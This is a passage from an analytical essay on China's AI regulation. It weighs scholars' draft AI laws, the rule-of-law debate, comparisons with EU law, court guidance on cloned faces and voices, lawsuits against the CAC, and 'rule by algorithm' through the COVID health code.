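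Algorithm filing has become a form of licensing in practice. The model law's negative list would make the licence requirement explicit and limit it to listed activities, so a company could find out in advance whether it needed permission. That is arguably closer to law-based governance than what the CAC does now. The draft also requires human control of AI and has developers of foundation models, the large models on which others build products, report on their social responsibility. The safe harbour added in version 3.0 would give providers of generative AI some protection from liability.

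The Scholars' Draft would let developers train models on copyrighted works in most cases, whereas the generative AI measures require them to respect intellectual property without giving details. It would also protect content people make with AI's help. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes the draft's liability rules as more comprehensive than those in the CASS model.

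Zhejiang's draft starts from a theory of what makes AI dangerous. Sun Xiaoxia, who presented the draft, argues that danger comes from a mismatch between what a system can carry out, its "cognitive maturity" and its task, rather than from how powerful it is. What it can carry out is graded in four levels, from assisting a person to acting autonomously. Cognitive maturity, also graded in four levels, covers how accurate the system is, whether it notices unusual inputs and whether a person can take over. Tasks are classed as low, general or high impact. A system that can run for hours but can't reliably spot an anomaly would be a poor match for work on which someone's safety depends. Regulators could move it to a simpler task instead of banning it.

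Tasks that affect life, liberty, dignity, jobs, education or welfare count as high-impact by default, as do tasks in the courts and administrative enforcement. This could bring the state's own use of AI under the strictest duties. A use would not be banned just for being high-impact, but some applications would be illegal at any level. Sun admits that the team still has to work out how to test cognitive maturity and how large a gap counts as a mismatch. Without those tests, companies and regulators could keep arguing over which grade a system deserves.

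Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) says that scholars credited the draft with protecting users and addressing companies' complaints about duplicate compliance work and too many pre-launch procedures. Sun's theory had already appeared in a June 2026 essay, *中國人工智能立法*, which warned against letting "risk anxiety" drive the law.

The drafts' main ideas contain little of the doctrine. Beijing Normal University's *China Released the First “Demonstration Artificial Intelligence Law 1.0(Expert Draft)”* describes the CASS model as a "Chinese-style governance approach" that balances development and security. This Party formula comes more from economic and security policy than from legal theory. The Scholars' Draft opens by invoking the Constitution, as major Chinese statutes usually do, and lists technological innovation as its first purpose. Sun's grades of capability, cognition and task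 could appear in almost any country's law. An official bill could still include the values clause, because the scholars were designing a regulatory system and the Party would decide what political language to add.

### Caution or industrial strategy?

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that China is deliberately lenient. In her view, the generative AI measures and the local AI laws do little to protect the public. The state uses them mainly to signal to companies and investors that it wants the industry to grow, and to help coordinate the people whose cooperation it needs. This leniency may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage over American and European rivals, but regulation may come too late to prevent accidents.

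The official explanation doesn't really contradict this. The headline of the Legal Daily interview translates as "put encouraging innovation and supporting development in a prominent position", and Zhi calls for tolerant supervision and room for trial and error. The disagreement is over whether growth is the main reason legislators have held back or one of several things they weigh.

A fair amount of evidence supports Zhang's view. When regulators relaxed the generative AI rules in 2023, they dropped some protections for users. The local laws still have "promotion" in their titles. The top court chose fault-based liability partly to protect innovation. The official who promised a comprehensive law in November works for the economic planning agency.

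But leniency doesn't explain everything. The political content rules stayed strict throughout. The 2026 measures on AI companions, which are mainly meant to protect users, became tougher between draft and final text. That is hard to reconcile with a state that puts the industry first, though companion apps matter much less to China's technological ambitions than large models do, so strict rules for them do little to hold those ambitions back. Zhang also wrote before those measures and before the newer local drafts, which include duties to explain decisions and protect workers.

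A better test would be whether regulators impose a rule that burdens an industry the leadership cares about. If a large model caused serious, nonpolitical harm, regulators would quickly issue a targeted rule under the official account, even if it slowed the leading companies, whereas under Zhang's account they would delay or issue a weak one. Enforcement records would also help, especially if they showed regulators easing off whenever foreign competition intensified.

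The timing and content of an official bill would be the most direct evidence. If officials finish summing up their experience and no bill appears, lack of knowledge will be a less convincing excuse. If one does appear, the main question will be whether it makes filing and security assessment statutory duties with serious penalties and gives users enforceable rights, or mostly supports research, data and computing power, as the article in the Cybersecurity Law does.

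## How the doctrine differs from liberal and rights-based models

Critics who describe China's AI rules as rule by law usually argue in three steps. First, a country has the rule of law only if law binds its highest power. Second, under the Chinese doctrine, no court or other legal body can overrule the Party leadership. Third, the AI rules come from that system, so they are tools of the Party and do not limit it. Opponents of this argument differ over which step they reject.

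### The rule-by-law argument, step by step

Chinese theorists mostly reject the premise that law must bind the Party from outside. Jiang Shigong, one of the best-known academic defenders of the Party's view of law, argues that China has an unwritten constitution as well as a written one, and that Party leadership is among its basic rules. If so, the Party is already part of the constitutional order, and it makes little sense to demand that law constrain it from outside. But Taisu Zhang and Tom Ginsburg point out in *China's Turn Toward Law* (2019) that Jiang's theory puts no substantive restrictions on the Party leadership.

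The official doctrine has moved in a similar direction. Liu and colleagues studied Xi Jinping Thought on the Rule of Law as a legal ideology and conclude that the Party is redefining legality as "coextensive with Party authority". It does this partly by including its internal regulations and its view of morality in the definition of law.

This answers the critics too easily. If whatever the leadership decides is lawful, the leadership can't act unlawfully, and "rule of law" places no limits on it. Yet Xi intends the term to exclude some ways of governing, since he contrasts it with "rule by man".

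Few people dispute the second step. In his answer on the Party and the law, Xi names nobody who could overrule the central leadership, and Zhang and Ginsburg call it implausible that law constrains Xi or the leadership "in any real sense". Chinese courts can't review laws against the Constitution, and the Supreme People's Court lacks the political capacity even to question a leadership decision. In the court's March 2026 work report, its president, Zhang Jun, listed the Party's "absolute leadership" among the principles the court had upheld.

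Zhang and Ginsburg reject the idea that Xi uses law only as a tool of control. After he took power in 2012, they write, the courts gained more financial independence from local governments, wider jurisdiction over disputes with officials and stronger powers to enforce judgments. In 2018 the Party moved much of its anti-corruption work into a state commission with a basis in the Constitution. They even count the removal of presidential term limits that year as evidence. Xi accepted political damage to make a formal amendment, which would have been pointless if the Constitution carried no authority.

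They give two reasons for the change. First, a central government that wants to control distant local officials needs rules and courts to do it. Second, the public has come to expect legality, and leaders who keep promoting law make it harder for themselves to abandon it later. This second reason describes a political constraint on the leadership.

Carl Minzner argued the opposite in 2011, describing a "turn against law". The Party was then steering disputes away from court judgments and towards mediation, and in 2008 it had put a man with no legal training in charge of the top court. Zhang and Ginsburg treat those years as a temporary reversal. Jerome Cohen accepts in *Rule of Law with Chinese Characteristics* that law-based governance has restrained the bureaucracy, but he notes that imperial law did the same without restraining the emperor.

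Cohen agrees with Zhang and Ginsburg on the facts more than their conclusions suggest. Zhang and Ginsburg accept the label "rule by law" but consider it incomplete. They also see no reason why a legalistic authoritarian state should be less oppressive for ordinary people than one that acts at its discretion. Xu (2019), in *The Changing Perspectives of Chinese Law*, makes the more modest complaint that abstract criticism hides real changes, such as the growth of case law.

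The political constraint is hard to test because it would be visible only when leaders wanted to break the law but held back. Zhang and Ginsburg's evidence is also mostly about courts and local officials, and it predates the AI rules.

A leadership that no law binds can still use law to bind a ministry, and often wants to. Rule by law at the top of the Chinese state therefore doesn't settle whether a citizen or a company can hold the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) to its own rules. That depends on the particular rights and remedies available to them.

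### What the European and Chinese texts provide

In *Digital Empires* (2023), Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, divides digital regulation into a market-driven American model, a state-driven Chinese model and a rights-driven European model. Bećirović-Alić and Gordanić (2026) make a similar distinction in *Governing Artificial Intelligence and Protecting Human Rights*, writing that human rights limit technology in the EU, whereas China treats technology as a means of political management.

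Three articles of the EU's AI Act of 2024 show how the European rights-based model works in practice. Article 27 requires certain organisations to assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they use it. It applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must identify who could be harmed and how, plan for human oversight, and notify the supervisory authority of the results. Article 85 lets anyone complain to that authority about a breach. Article 86 lets people demand an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly affects them.

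The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for all three. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, including the impact assessment, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing. A delay would also weaken Article 86, which relies on the same high-risk category. With or without the delay, the impact assessment has almost no record of use to compare with Chinese practice.

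In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature the first binding international treaty on AI. States that join must provide effective remedies for human rights violations caused by AI systems. The main duties cover public authorities, and each state has some choice over how to deal with private companies. Bećirović-Alić and Gordanić counted about 50 signatories and none of the five ratifications the treaty needs to enter into force.

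Chinese law contains some of the rights found in liberal and rights-based models. Users of generative AI services can complain to the authorities. Under Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, people can demand an explanation when an automated decision based on their data has a major effect on their interests, and they can refuse a decision made by automation alone. The law formally covers state bodies too, but when one of them breaks it, Article 68 leaves correction to a higher state body or to the data protection authorities, which include the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

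Bećirović-Alić and Gordanić are most persuasive here. They point to the broad exceptions for national security and social stability and to the lack of an independent supervisor. They also argue that algorithm filing makes algorithms transparent to the state but leaves citizens without real protection. That argument largely holds even though regulators publish part of each filing, because a person can't use the published part to challenge a decision.

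Bećirović-Alić and Gordanić overdraw the contrast with Europe in places. They present truthful output as a duty under the 2023 generative AI measures, but regulators softened that requirement before issuing the final text. Bećirović-Alić and Gordanić do warn against too rigid a contrast, and list European weaknesses such as permitted forms of biometric surveillance, wide police exceptions and uneven enforcement of data protection law. The AI Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so Europeans would have to rely on other laws when their intelligence services use such systems.

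Chinese writers tend to describe their model as putting development first, and they don't see this as a failure to protect people. In *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), a report from the state broadcaster's 央视新闻, Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University commented on the Supreme People's Court's new guidance on AI disputes. Shen argued that the greatest insecurity is a failure to develop, and compared rules to a seat belt that lets the industry go faster. The court's guidance is a good test of how much protection such a model can give.

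### A person whose face is cloned

Suppose a company makes a digital double of a woman from her photographs without asking her and uses it to sell cosmetics. Under Article 4 of the Supreme People's Court's opinions of 7 September 2026, courts should support her claim if people can recognise her and the company has used or published the double. The same applies to a synthetic voice trained on recordings of her. If the double spreads falsehoods that lower her standing, she can also claim for damage to her reputation.

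A woman whose face a company has copied with an AI tool normally has to show fault. That should be easy against the company if it copied her face deliberately, but it is harder against the tool's provider. Under Article 7, she must notify the provider and include preliminary evidence and proof of her identity. If the provider then fails to act promptly, such as by stopping the output or blocking the prompts, it can be liable too.

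A video may spread faster than a court can decide a lawsuit, so Article 8 explains how courts should use existing injunctions under the Civil Code. China Youth Daily (2026), in *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*, reports the court's example of a person whose face has been used in fake sexual material. If delay would cause damage that is hard to repair, a judge can order the user to stop and order the platform and AI provider to help contain the damage. Shen noted that these orders must not go further than necessary, partly to leave platforms room to develop.

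The opinions also strengthen some of the regulators' weaker rules, such as the ban on unreasonable price discrimination. Courts are now to award damages when a business uses an algorithm to discriminate this way and causes customers loss. Shoppers defrauded through an AI-generated celebrity can claim punitive damages.

According to Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, the guidance is judicial policy rather than legislation or a formal judicial interpretation, although it carries considerable practical authority. The court's own newspaper, People's Court Daily (2026), acknowledges in *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* that victims struggle with proof, missing complaint channels and the cost of suing. The guidance also helps developers by generally allowing them to train models on personal information that is already lawfully public, within reasonable limits, unless the person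 has expressly refused or would be seriously affected.

The court was protecting the industry, but members of its judicial committee also wanted judges to restrain developers' drive for profit and make them take more responsibility for safety. The newspaper also mentions two earlier cases over false AI output. In the first, the provider escaped liability, and in the second, the provider was held responsible after its model invented criminal charges.

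In the EU, the woman could demand deletion and compensation under the General Data Protection Regulation, and she could also rely on national law on image and reputation. A platform that ignored a valid notice could lose its protection from liability. The AI Act would not give her damages, and the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. She would probably get much the same result under EU or Chinese law, and the Chinese guidance is arguably clearer about cloned faces and voices.

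*Algorithm Power and Legal Boundaries* (2025) finds that China lacks specific safeguards for AI in policing and the courts. It reports that some Chinese cities have shown jaywalkers' faces, names and identity numbers on public screens. The September opinions deal with civil disputes and crimes, so they offer little help when the state uses a person's face, as with a police camera.

### A chatbot provider that contests an order

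If the CAC suspends a chatbot because it considers an answer about political history an incitement to subversion, the company can sue under the Administrative Litigation Law, which covers penalties including fines and suspensions. The agency must then prove that it acted lawfully. A court can annul the order under Article 70 for inadequate evidence, misapplied law, faulty procedure, excess or abuse of power, or clear impropriety.

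These grounds are real and would work best on technical points. A company could argue that a fine exceeded the legal maximum. It might also sue if the CAC missed the deadline for processing a complete algorithm filing. If a court enforced that deadline, it would be harder for the CAC to treat the filing requirement as a licensing requirement.

The company would find it much harder to challenge the rule behind the order. Article 13 excludes direct lawsuits against departmental rules. Article 53 lets a company ask the court to examine lower-level official documents as part of its case, but not departmental rules. The one opening is Article 63, under which judges decide cases on the basis of statutes and higher regulations and only "refer to" departmental rules. This leaves them room to disregard a departmental rule that conflicts with higher law.

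In a 2012 guiding case about salt, the Supreme People's Court similarly told judges not to apply local government rules that created licences or penalties in breach of national law. But a judge's refusal to apply a rule affects only the case being decided, and the rule remains in force. The State Council, not the courts, can annul a ministry's rule.

In the chatbot case, the company would also struggle to show that the rule conflicts with a higher law. The Cybersecurity Law already bans incitement to subversion and promotes the core socialist values. The Constitution guarantees freedom of speech, but a court can't strike down a rule for violating it. The company could still argue that the answer was not incitement, but a judge who agreed would have to overrule the CAC on a question of ideology. *Interpreting the Rule of Law in China*, an interview in the Made in China Journal, explains that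 the Party delegates routine governance to state institutions but keeps political and ideological matters for itself. A judge would therefore have more freedom to question a routine penalty, such as a fine over a missing complaints portal.

The CAC is both a state agency and the office of a Party commission, which can also make it harder to sue. The law covers administrative acts, so a company might have nothing to challenge in court if officials passed on an instruction in the Party commission's name. The company would also need the CAC to accept its next filing, which is a good commercial reason not to sue.

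In Europe, the company could challenge both the order and the law behind it. A national judge can ask the EU's Court of Justice whether an EU law is valid. In 2014, that court struck down an entire directive on storing communications data because it interfered too much with privacy. National courts can also stop government algorithms. *Algorithm Power and Legal Boundaries* describes how a Dutch court ruled in 2020 against SyRI, a secret system for detecting welfare fraud, because it violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights.

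In 2022 the EU's General Court upheld a ban on the Russian broadcaster RT France, imposed after the invasion of Ukraine, but it first had to decide whether the ban was compatible with freedom of expression. A Chinese court could not review the CAC's rules in this way. On this evidence, "rule by law" fairly describes the political content rules, but it is too crude for the private-law protections, which give people claims they can take to court.

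### Algorithms that do the work of law

Both cases assume that law is still the state's main way of governing. Michelle Miao's *Rule by Algorithm* (2025), in the Columbia Journal of Transnational Law, argues that this assumption is becoming less reliable. She thinks scholars should spend less time asking whether China has rule of law or rule by law, and more on whether algorithms are taking over the functions of law.

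Her main example is China's COVID-19 health code, which assigned each person a colour that determined whether they could board a train or enter a hospital. No police officer or judge had to issue an order, and people could not see how the system had assigned their colour. Her other example is social credit, a collection of local and departmental schemes that reward or restrict people and businesses according to their records.

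Miao argues that algorithms offer authoritarian rulers three advantages over law. They carry out central instructions without relying on officials who might resist or reinterpret them. They can also watch and adjust behaviour continuously, whereas law uses broad categories such as "allowed" and "prohibited". And they look neutral, so a red health code attracts less argument than a law restricting travel. She calls the result "algorithmic authoritarianism", but says that algorithms supplement law in routine matters and bypass it in politically sensitive ones, without replacing it altogether.

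The best objection is that the systems did not work so smoothly. Chuncheng Liu, who studied the health code through interviews and media reports, found that running it took a great deal of hidden human work and that errors, breakdowns and exclusions often disrupted it. Social credit is an even weaker example of automated rule. According to *Automating Governance in China*, some of its functions use traditional bureaucratic methods of collecting and entering data.

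In June 2022, people who had lost access to their savings at rural banks travelled to the city of Zhengzhou to protest and found that their health codes had turned red. Local officials had misused the system, affecting 1,317 depositors, and the city's discipline authorities punished five officials. The case is hard to reconcile with the idea that algorithms remove officials' discretion, since officials used the code to exercise theirs. But it fits Miao's larger worry, because people lost their freedom of movement without a legal order, and the officials were punished through discipline rather than through a court ruling on the depositors' rights.

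Miao's examples may therefore show a gap in the law more than its decline. The national AI rules mostly restrain companies, and the law never did much to control the state's own algorithms. The disclosure duties in Hangzhou's draft law would begin to fill that gap.
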